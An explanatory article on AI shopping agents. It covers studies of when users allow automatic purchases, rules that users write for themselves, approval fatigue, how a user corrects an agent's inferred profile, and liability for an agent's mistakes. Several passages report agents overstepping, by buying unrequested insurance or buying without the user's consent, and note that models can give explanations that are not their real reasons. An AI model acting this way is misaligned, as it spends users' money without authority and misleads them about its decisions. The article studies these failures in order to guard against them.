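Fifteen annotators provided the human labels for the comparison. Each read a shopper's profile, treated it as their own, and chose the furthest action they would let the agent take without asking. One person labelled all 270 cases and the others labelled 60 each, which gave 1,110 labels.

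Even when everything was favourable, people did not want the agent to buy automatically in 37 of 63 labels. In 33 they wanted to confirm first, and in four they wanted no purchase. So an agent that buys whenever the product is right will go too far for many users, even when nothing is wrong with the offer.

Shimizu and colleagues measured overreach by scoring the three levels 0, 1 and 2 and averaging how far each model went beyond each annotator's answer. Under the most permissive instruction, four models averaged above 0.85, nearly a full level too far. The most careful models erred in the other direction by up to 0.61 of a level, so Ruth would find them safer but more tiresome.

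The annotators often disagreed, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed most about final sales and least about price and poor fit. Either people differ on when an agent may buy without asking, or many of the annotators were unsure and would have answered differently the next day. No annotator judged the same case twice, so the researchers can't fully separate these explanations.

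### Learning one person's line

The researchers argue indirectly that at least part of the disagreement is real. Each person's answers helped predict their other answers, which wouldn't happen if the answers were just noise. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to each annotator's labels to predict whether that person would allow an automatic purchase. The regression gives each factor a weight, as the choice model for coffee did for brand and price. With 30 to 40 labels from one person, the model predicted that person's remaining answers with a median accuracy of 0.79, ranging from 0.61 to 0.93. In a related comparison, a model fitted to everyone else's labels did much worse.

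The 0.79 is less impressive than it sounds. Most people refuse automatic purchase most of the time, so always guessing each person's more common answer was right 68% of the time. The best single combination of model and instruction reached 72%. In a fuller version of the test, which also used information from the other annotators, the person had authorised only about 65% of the purchases that the agent would have made automatically under the learned line.

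Collecting the labels is also hard. At one coffee order a month, Ruth would need three years to give 36 real answers, so the agent would have to ask her about invented purchases. Her answers might then apply only to the kind of purchase she was asked about. Shimizu and colleagues fitted a line to each person's answers about clothes and used it to predict the same person's answers about hotels, then did the reverse. These predictions were right 31% to 32% of the time, about as often as random guessing among three levels. Predictions within either category were right 83% to 91% of the time.

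The study's explanation is that the same factors matter for hotels and clothing, but people weigh them differently. Automatic purchase was allowed in 50% of the hotel answers and 25% of the clothing answers. Perhaps free cancellation makes a booking feel easier to undo than a clothing order that costs about $8 to return. This part of the study relies on a single annotator, who was a member of the research team, so it is more useful as a warning than as a measurement.

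### Putting the line in writing

Shimizu and colleagues also turned each annotator's weights into a short policy card, such as "confirm first when non-returnable", and added it to the model's instructions. The table shows how often some of the models bought automatically when that annotator had not allowed it.

| Model | Without the card | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 11% |
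| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 48% |

All sixteen models improved, by 35 percentage points on average, but they failed to make 36% of the automatic purchases that people had allowed, up from 15%. The researchers wrote each card from the same cases they used for the test, so the result shows that models can mostly follow a written rule, but not that the rule would suit later purchases.

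To deal with missing information, a second, cheaper model checked each purchase before it was made. It read only the shopper's main concern and the product information, and judged whether the information resolved the concern. This check caught every purchase made on weak evidence, while relying on the buying model's own reading of the evidence would have caught only 60%. Under the most permissive instruction, the shopper had to confirm about a quarter as many purchases as if the agent had always asked. The evidence in these cases was clearly present, clearly absent or plainly contradictory, which is seldom true of real product pages.

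The annotators role-played with no money at stake, and they came from the researchers' own circle. Two were also authors and supplied 30% of the labels. With their labels excluded, the others still withheld automatic purchase in 25 of 45 labels for the ideal offer. All three authors work at ZOZO Research, the research arm of a Japanese fashion retailer. A retailer would presumably like agents to buy more freely, and most of the findings go against that interest. But a retailer would also benefit from a method that made automatic purchases acceptable, so an independent repeat of the learning experiment would be useful.

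### When people write the rules themselves

Ruth could skip the labels and write down what her agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as adding $12 travel insurance or buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested.

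The first group approved or denied every action. In the second, a model approved eight harmless actions and participants decided on the rest. The 35 people in the third wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action | Model decided what to ask | Wrote rules |
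|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of questions | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approved the insurance when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Approved the lounge pass when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |

The rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did, after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the second group was less certain. Writing rules reduced the number of questions but didn't reliably save time.

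The rules did little harm, because most of them required the agent to ask first. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 about money. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 15 were permitted by "allow" rules and the other 133 were approved by the participants themselves.

Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the people with rules had fewer questions to answer than those who were asked to approve everything. Selection doesn't explain much of the gap either. Anyone who had chosen "never" for spending wasn't asked about the insurance, so those who were asked may have been more willing to buy it. But 19 of those 31 people said yes, and even if the other four had all refused, the rate would be 54%, well above the 35% in the group without rules. People who had set up a safeguard may have felt that the checking was already done, but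 Yan says the study can't show why they approved the insurance more often.

One could also object that a purchase stops being overreach once the user approves it. Some participants may have decided that $12 for insurance was sensible, especially since they weren't spending their own money. Yan has some evidence that participants wavered. Before the task, they had said whether they would want this kind of action to happen automatically, only after the agent asked, or never. On 56 occasions, someone who had said "never" wrote a rule telling the agent to ask, and was later asked. They approved the action 24 times, which might reflect a lapse or a change of mind.

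Yan assigned some later participants only to the rule-writing group, which weakens the randomisation, but the gap was slightly larger among the people recruited before them. The study simulated a single day in about eleven minutes, so it gives little evidence of how someone would use such rules over a year.

### Why "ask first" is a weak answer

Shimizu and colleagues' study counted a model as correct if it asked when the annotator wanted to be asked, but didn't test what happened next. Yan studied what happened once people were asked, and found that among people with rules, about two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about still went ahead. So a policy card that makes an agent ask more often protects Ruth only to the extent that she reads its questions. A card that spares her needless questions might also help, by making her more likely to read the rest, although neither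 study tested that.

The two studies also used very different rules. Yan's "spend money" category covers both the airport ride that the user requested and the lounge pass that she didn't, so people had good reason to choose "ask". Shimizu's cards can distinguish a returnable jumper from a final sale. But coarse categories can't be the only reason people avoided firm rules, because 23 of 35 people still chose "ask" for private information, even though every such action in Yan's day was overreach. They didn't know what would happen that day, which gave them a reason not to commit to "never".

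Studies of programmers, who have worked with agents for longer, show that constant requests for approval can lead people to approve carelessly or let the agent act without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, people had let the agent act without asking, which the paper attributes to the hundreds of questions per session they would otherwise have had to answer. Software workers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and becoming less careful over time. The paper concludes that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue and shouldn't be treated as a preference.

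Ruth won't face hundreds of questions over coffee and shoes, but an online grocery order can include dozens of items, and few people want to approve each one. An agent can instead ask for approval of the whole basket, as some coding agents do with a plan, but the user may then miss one odd item. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this as a choice between fatigue and security. Among the systems it surveyed, no commercial product used the one approach claimed to avoid that choice, which is to ask only when the risk is high.

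A rough calculation shows where a question is worth the trouble. Let p be the chance that a purchase is a mistake, L what the mistake would cost, d the chance that Ruth catches it when asked, and c what the interruption costs her. The agent should ask if:

p × L × d > c

Suppose her usual $25 coffee order is a mistake 2% of the time and an unfamiliar pair of shoes 20% of the time. The table uses two values of d from Yan's study: 60% for people who approved everything and a third for those who were asked under their own rules.

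| Purchase | Cost of a mistake | Value of asking, d = 60% | Value of asking, d = ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual coffee | $25 | $0.30 | $0.17 |
| Shoes with $8 return postage | $8 | $0.96 | $0.53 |
| Sale shoes, no returns | $98 | $11.76 | $6.53 |

Suppose Ruth would pay 50 cents to avoid an interruption. The agent should then buy the coffee without asking, but it clearly should ask about the sale shoes. The returnable shoes are a close call, though needing a trip to the post office to return them would favor asking. Coffee, like the sale shoes, usually can't be returned, but Ruth knows what she is getting and has little to lose.

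### Rules for coffee, shoes and crisps

After NatWest, Bank of America and other lenders warned about shopping agents, ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* advised people to approve every purchase and set firm spending limits. Approving every purchase is sensible with an unfamiliar seller, but for things Ruth buys all the time, it uses up attention she will need for the shoes. She would do better to decide what she can in advance, both what the agent may buy and what it may not, and have it ask about the rest.

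| | Buy without asking | Ask first | Don't buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Her usual order from her usual shop, up to $28, at least three weeks after the last one | If the price is higher or the coffee is out of stock, and on every fourth order | A second order while one is on its way |
| Shoes | Nothing | Any pair that meets her conditions | Over $140, containing the glue she is allergic to, from a seller with no ratings, or without returns unless she has run in that model before |
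| Crisps | One usual packet every other Friday | Nothing | Any other packet, unless she requests it |

The coffee rule names the product, the shop, the price and the timing, so the agent has almost nothing left to judge. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) uses a similarly narrow permission in one of its test scenarios, where a user lets the agent make a specified £160 purchase but must still approve any claim for a replacement. The agent still asks her about every fourth coffee order to interrupt the feedback loop, not to prevent overreach. A notice with a day to cancel would let her stop an order in a month when she is away.

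Her shoes have no automatic column because she buys them once a year, the last pair hurt her knees, and more data wouldn't make the next choice routine. She should have the agent show two or three pairs with none selected, and put the return terms and the evidence about cushioning next to each price, because "Buy these for $98?" would invite a yes. The agent should also ask when it has a short list, before it fills in a checkout form. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming at intermediate steps made tasks 13.54% faster, and 81% of participants preferred it. A notice that two pairs are left may be a reason to ask sooner, but the agent must still ask before buying.

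Under these rules, the $98 shoes fall in the last column. If Ruth had worn that model before, the agent could bring them to her.

The five factors leave out her wish to eat fewer crisps. The packet is cheap, familiar, in stock and exactly what she likes, so an agent that learned from those factors alone when to buy without asking would probably buy it every week. Asking every Friday would mean asking when she is most tempted, so the agent keeps to her rule of one packet every other Friday and gives her a single reminder if she requests more.

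A monthly limit of $200 applies to all three. Ruth should set it with the payment provider if she can, because the provider can block a payment even if the agent decides to make it. A rule written only in the agent's instructions works only if the model follows it, and the weakest model in Shimizu's test ignored its card in almost half the cases that mattered.

Few products in late 2026 could apply everything in the table. Amazon's price trigger doesn't account for when she last bought coffee. According to Infostart, Google's Universal Cart watches prices and stock across several shops but doesn't buy by itself. ChatGPT Wallet asks every time. Downes writes in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know* that British payment rules largely keep fully autonomous agents off the market because they require "active consent" at the point of sale. Proposals for permission systems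 already exist. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 of them with five commercial agents and found sizable differences in how much control the two groups offer.

The rules will need to change as prices and habits change. Yan suggests that an agent could detect repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. If Ruth approves coffee at $30 four months in a row, the agent could offer to raise her limit. It shouldn't raise the limit on its own, because she may have approved some of those purchases without reading the requests.

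## How wrong preferences are noticed and corrected

Suppose Ruth approves a $135 pair of running shoes, and they arrive in her size. Three weeks later, her knees hurt again after half an hour of running. She has worn the shoes outdoors, so she can't return them, and she puts them in a cupboard. Her agent records the order as "delivered, not returned", as it would if she loved the shoes.

### What the agent can learn after a purchase

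A return shows that Ruth didn't want to keep something, but the agent also needs the reason. If she says the shoes were too narrow, it should look for a wider fit without changing how it rates the brand. If she says they arrived after her trip, she is complaining about delivery, which has nothing to do with her taste in shoes. Some people also order two sizes intending to return one.

A complaint usually includes a reason, which makes it more useful than a return without one. But mildly disappointed users may not bother to complain, and very disappointed ones may leave. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), a law firm's summary of recent work by UK regulators, cites a survey in which 60% of consumers said they would stop using an AI shopping agent after one mistake. Fewer would probably do so in practice, but a company that studies only its remaining customers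 will still overestimate how well its agent understands people.

Users can
 easily rate a recommendation, but the rating is hard to interpret. In its help page *About Alexa for Shopping*, Amazon invites customers to press thumbs up or thumbs down in the assistant's window. If Ruth presses thumbs down on a recommendation for running shoes, she might dislike the shoes, the price or the long-winded answer. She also gives the rating before she has run in the shoes, so it can't reflect how they feel on a run.

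Edits to the next order are better evidence of what a user wants. If the agent puts coffee A in the basket and Ruth swaps it for B, she has made an effort to get B while A was available. The swap might only reflect a change of mood, so the agent shouldn't rewrite her profile after one. If she removes the crisps, she may be cutting down or may still have a packet at home. The items she leaves in the basket reveal less, because people tend to accept what is already there.

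Users don't comment on most purchases, and how much an agent can infer from their silence depends on how readily they complain. Suppose the agent buys Ruth the same coffee each month. She is equally likely to like or dislike it, and she never complains about coffee she likes. If she would complain about half the bags she disliked, a year without complaints would be almost conclusive evidence that she likes the coffee. If she would complain about only 5% of them, there is a 54% chance that she would dislike all 12 bags and never complain (0.95¹²), so a year without complaints raises the probability that she likes the coffee only from 50% to 65%. Even 65% is too high, because someone who didn't complain about the first bag is unlikely to complain about the seventh.

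None of these signals tells the agent about the shoes it passed over, because Ruth can't complain about a better pair she never saw. Similarly, the Project Deal participants hardly noticed when a weaker model had bargained for them.

### A profile the user can read

Ruth could catch some errors earlier if she could read and correct her profile. In the Shopping Companion tests, GPT-5 did somewhat better when simulated users could point out wrong or missing inferences. Real people's feelings about what a machine has concluded about them also affect which corrections they want to make.

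In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) studied those reactions with a tool called the Reflective Layer. It first extracts facts from a user's exported ChatGPT history, for example that the user woke up with a fever and asked for help with a sick-leave note. It then draws inferences from these facts, such as that the user may feel under pressure to work while ill. It gives each inference a confidence score and a sensitivity score, and the user can trace the inference back to the messages behind it.

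Eighteen regular ChatGPT users explored their own results for about 15 minutes. Each then picked six inferences that stood out, one from each of six categories, including interests, relationships and goals. The tool added the most sensitive remaining inference from each category. Participants rated 215 inferences on scales from 1 to 5, 12 per person except for one person who had 11.

The 18 participants considered 77% of the inferences accurate and were neutral about another 7%, which leaves about 16% they considered wrong. They were more curious than upset, and their average comfort was 4.0, but 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Inferences that were both intrusive and surprising had the lowest average comfort, 1.74, compared with 4.82 for those that were neither. Fifteen participants wondered how the system could have inferred such things.

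Participants sometimes objected to accurate inferences. Fifteen accurate inferences made them uncomfortable, compared with 22 wrong ones. They also thought 23 of the 166 inferences they considered accurate weren't worth the system knowing. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

The tool mistook a detail in a pasted job advert for a fact about the applicant, treated a single request as a habit, and wrongly drew conclusions about the user from messages somebody else had written on a shared account. An agent that places orders can make similar mistakes when it learns from a gift, a one-off purchase or a flatmate's coffee.

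Participants wanted different controls for different problems. They wanted to correct or withdraw false inferences, and one imagined replying, "chat, you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time." Some were content for the system to keep accurate but private inferences if they could restrict who used them. Participants also wanted temporary facts to expire and to approve each use by an outside company. The table applies these controls to Ruth's profile.

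| What the profile contains | Evidence | What Ruth does |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal to coffee A | Four orders, three of them while the rival was out of stock | Corrects it: either coffee is fine |
| Sore knees after half an hour | She told the agent | Keeps it, for choosing shoes only |
| Drinks instant coffee | One jar, bought before a camping trip | Lets it expire |
| Wears size 44 trail shoes | One order, for her nephew | Withdraws it and marks the order as a gift |

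She needs the second column to make these decisions. Monteiro and colleagues likewise found that participants used the original messages to work out what had gone wrong and what to do about it.

Participants were most comfortable when the AI platform used an inference to improve later conversations (an average of 3.75), and much less comfortable when advertisers used it (2.58) or an outside tool used it to act on their behalf (2.34). These recipients overlap in shopping, since Amazon runs the assistant, sells the advertising and completes the purchase. The study paired each recipient with a single purpose, so it can't show whether people objected to the recipient or the purpose.

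The study was small, and its participants were unusually familiar with AI. The 16% isn't an estimate of how often AI profiles are wrong, because participants chose half the inferences for being striking and the tool chose the other half for being sensitive. The tool's inferences only approximate those a commercial assistant might make. Participants were the only judges of accuracy, so a flattering mistake could easily pass; Ruth, for example, might approve "tries to eat healthily" even if it were wrong.

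### Reasons, questions and reviews

Few people will regularly read a long profile, but an agent can show them the relevant part with each purchase. If it says "I chose coffee A because you've bought it four times", Ruth can reply that the other one was sold out. The stated reason has to be the real one, but a language model can write a convincing explanation that had little to do with its choice. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured products in the top left corner of the mock shop, and shoppers would not expect an explanation to give that as the reason. It is safer for the agent to save the records and product details it is using before it chooses, and to link its explanation to those.

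An agent can also test an inference by asking the user about it. "You've never bought brand B. Do you dislike it, or haven't you tried it?" is a better question than "You seem to avoid brand B; is that still so?" because it leaves both possibilities open. The second question encourages a yes and presupposes that the user was avoiding B in the first place.

Questions like this can be more useful than a request to approve one purchase, because a wrong inference affects every later order. Suppose the agent is 82% sure that Ruth is loyal to coffee A, which costs $3 more than the rival. If it is wrong, it wastes $36 a year on monthly orders. The expected waste is 18% of that, or about $6.50, which is well above the 50 cents that an interruption costs her, so the agent should ask. At 99.8% confidence, the expected waste is only seven cents, and it should not ask. This calculation assumes that the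 agent's confidence is justified. If the agent has ignored the stock-outs, it will be too confident that Ruth is loyal to coffee A and may not ask when it should.

A periodic review can catch patterns that no single purchase reveals. Ruth's review could show what she spent against her $200 monthly limit, how many packets of crisps she bought against the number she wanted, and which orders the agent chose on its own. The agent has to compare the purchases with her stated aims. If it compares them with its own profile of her, they will match, because the profile produced them.

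Suppose the review shows that the agent followed the crisps rule but Ruth bought two extra packets herself. The agent could ask whether the rule still suits her. It shouldn't simply assume that she wants more crisps or that it should be stricter. The agent won't know about any packets she bought with cash, so the review may be wrong when it shows her on target.

### What deleting a memory leaves behind

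Monteiro and colleagues distinguish memory, which consists of facts taken from what a user has said, from inference, which goes beyond those facts. They note that current chatbot platforms let users read and delete stored memories. Deleting a memory doesn't necessarily delete the conclusions drawn from it. Suppose Ruth mentions her sore knees, and the agent stores that remark and concludes that she will pay extra for cushioning. If she deletes the remark, the agent will keep the conclusion unless the developer designed the system to record where it came from and delete it too.

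Amazon lets customers review and manage their conversations, including those about shopping, on its Review Alexa History page. Its help page for the shopping assistant doesn't describe a way to see every preference inferred from purchases, or explain whether deleting a conversation also removes the preferences inferred from it. The assistant shares its memory between Amazon's shop and Alexa devices, so a wrong inference made in one could carry over to the other.

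Even a completely deleted preference may return. If Ruth deletes "loyal to coffee A" but the four orders remain in her history, the agent can draw the same conclusion next month. She would do better to replace it with a statement of her own, such as "I don't mind which of these two I get". The agent should give that statement priority over the old orders and keep it when rewriting the rest of her profile.

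In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, William Malcolm (2026) advises people to learn how to switch off, edit or delete an agent's memory, and to check the agent's permissions regularly. Malcolm is an executive director at the UK's data protection regulator, which plans to publish guidance for organisations in spring 2027.

### Undoing a purchase

Correcting the profile doesn't get Ruth's money back. ConsumerAffairs and Modern Retail both describe a 24-hour window for cancelling Amazon's automatic orders. If Ruth sees the notice, she has time to stop a duplicate order or a purchase she no longer needs, but the window doesn't help with a fault she can discover only on a run.

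On 14 April 2026, American Express announced a protection specifically for mistakes by AI agents, according to Fortune (2026). The company's *The next generation of commerce* includes terms that describe it as a future benefit for US cardholders. The agent must be registered with American Express and send it the "purchase intent" that the cardholder approved. If the purchase doesn't match that intent, the cardholder first tries to return it, then claims the full price and other reasonable charges. American Express may reject a claim if the intent was subjective or impossible to verify, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples.

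An instruction like "wide running shoes, size 39, under $140" helps the agent choose and gives Ruth evidence of the mistake if a narrow pair arrives, which "comfortable shoes" might not do. She should also read the intent before approving it, because if the agent has added "brand A only" based on its own inference, her approval turns that guess into her instruction.

European shoppers have a broader right. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, people who buy goods online can generally cancel the purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. Ruth wouldn't have to prove that her agent had made a mistake, and a shop couldn't remove the right by calling the shoes a final sale. She would normally pay the return postage. Some goods are excluded, such as food that spoils quickly, and the seller can reduce the refund if she uses the goods more than needed to check them.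 She could try on the shoes indoors and still get a full refund, but a half-hour run on wet pavements would probably reduce it.

The United States has no general equivalent for online orders. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It recognises contracts formed by automated systems even when no person has reviewed them, so Ruth can't escape an order just because she never saw it. But it lets an individual undo an error made while dealing with a seller's automated system, such as typing 100 instead of 10, if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them.

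The law doesn't clearly cover a bad choice by the buyer's own AI agent. A shop could argue that the agent had a chance to correct the order because the checkout page showed it before payment.

| Remedy | What Ruth has to do | Would it help with the shoes in her cupboard? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cancellation window | Cancel an automatic order within 24 hours | No, it closes before she can try them |
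| American Express' cover | Try a return, then show that the purchase departed from what she approved | No, they match what she approved |
| EU right of withdrawal | Tell the seller within 14 days of delivery | No, she found out after three weeks |
| US electronic transactions law | Report an error promptly and return the goods unused | No, she has run in them |

These remedies work well for mistakes that are visible at checkout or on delivery. A wrong belief about Ruth's knees usually takes longer to notice. A shop that accepts returns of worn shoes for 60 days would protect her better than any of these four remedies, so the agent should give such return terms significant weight when it compares pairs.

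### Who pays when the profile was wrong

Suppose Ruth asks for coffee without naming a brand, and the agent buys brand A for $9 because it has concluded she is loyal to it. She would have been equally happy with the rival brand at $6. The shop sent what the agent ordered, and the purchase doesn't conflict with anything she approved. Unless the company behind the agent compensates her, she bears the $3 loss.

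Three dollars isn't worth a dispute, but the same problem can arise with a non-refundable hotel. The company's obligations then depend on its terms and on where the customer lives. Bambridge (2026), in *Meta’s UK rollout for its Muse AI agent*, reports for Politico that Meta accepts more responsibility for Muse's mistakes in the UK than in the US. According to El Balad's *بوليتيكو*, an Arabic summary of Politico's comparison, the US terms cap Meta's liability at $250, except for gross negligence, deliberate misconduct or fraud, while the UK terms have no cap. The US terms also exclude liability for unintended, wrong or unauthorised actions by the agent, as far as the law allows.

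In the UK, Meta must use "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse, according to Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026), which cites WIRED. This standard covers how well Meta does its work and doesn't guarantee that every purchase will be right, so a single wrong guess about Ruth's taste probably wouldn't breach it. Her case would be stronger if the agent had ignored a correction she had made, or kept making an error that Meta knew about. El Balad notes that no court has yet tested how the standard applies to harm caused by AI agents.

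The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, pressed Meta over its terms before Muse launched in the UK on 24 November 2026. The CMA (2026) said that day that Meta had made the terms fairer, and that an agent's terms shouldn't surprise customers about who is responsible when something goes wrong. It also told suppliers to explain an agent's limitations and let customers easily control how much the agent does on its own.

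Under the CMA's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is as responsible for its AI agent as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. In one example, a service's agent asks customers for their preferences and recommends the cheapest matching deals. If the agent keeps suggesting deals that don't match, the business should fix the problem quickly. Companies that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

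The guidance helps less when the agent correctly follows a preference it has wrongly inferred. Media Drum World points out that the guidance covers agents businesses use with their customers, and doesn't directly settle what happens when someone's own assistant misreads their instructions. According to the law firm Ashurst, a CMA policy paper discusses a personal shopping agent and lists accepting liability for the agent's actions among the safeguards. That would help Ruth, though a recommended safeguard is weaker than a right to a refund.

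US law is no clearer. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 supports contracts made by electronic agents if their actions are legally attributable to the person they bind, but it doesn't specify when an AI's mistake is attributable to its user. In June 2026, Congressman Bill Foster questioned whether the law offered enough certainty about payments that go wrong because of an agent, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

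The payment method may also affect who bears the loss. British credit card customers can sometimes claim from the card company for purchases between £100 and £30,000, but the consumer group Which? says it isn't yet known whether this protection covers purchases made through an AI platform. Media Drum World contrasts Muse, which pays by card, with an agent that bought nine mini pizzas in a UK trial using a bank mandate that capped each payment and the monthly total. Such caps limit how much a mistake can cost, but they don't make anyone else responsible for it.

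Media Drum World warns that if Ruth taps "yes" on a wrong order, she may find it harder to argue that the mistake wasn't hers. Target's terms go further and treat whatever its agent buys as authorised by the customer. Yet an approval screen that shows the shoes, the price and the card may not show that the agent chose the shoes based on wrong information about her.

A record of the agent's reasoning would make these disputes easier to settle. Lewis Silkin reports that some respondents to the UK regulators' work asked for traceable logs of what agents do, and the firm advises businesses to record an agent's actions, its permissions and who was responsible for each step. For preference errors, the log should also show whether Ruth stated a preference or the agent inferred it, and from what evidence. The company that runs the agent would normally hold this log but could also be the one that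 has to pay, so Ruth should keep her own copy of her instructions, anything she approves and the order confirmation.
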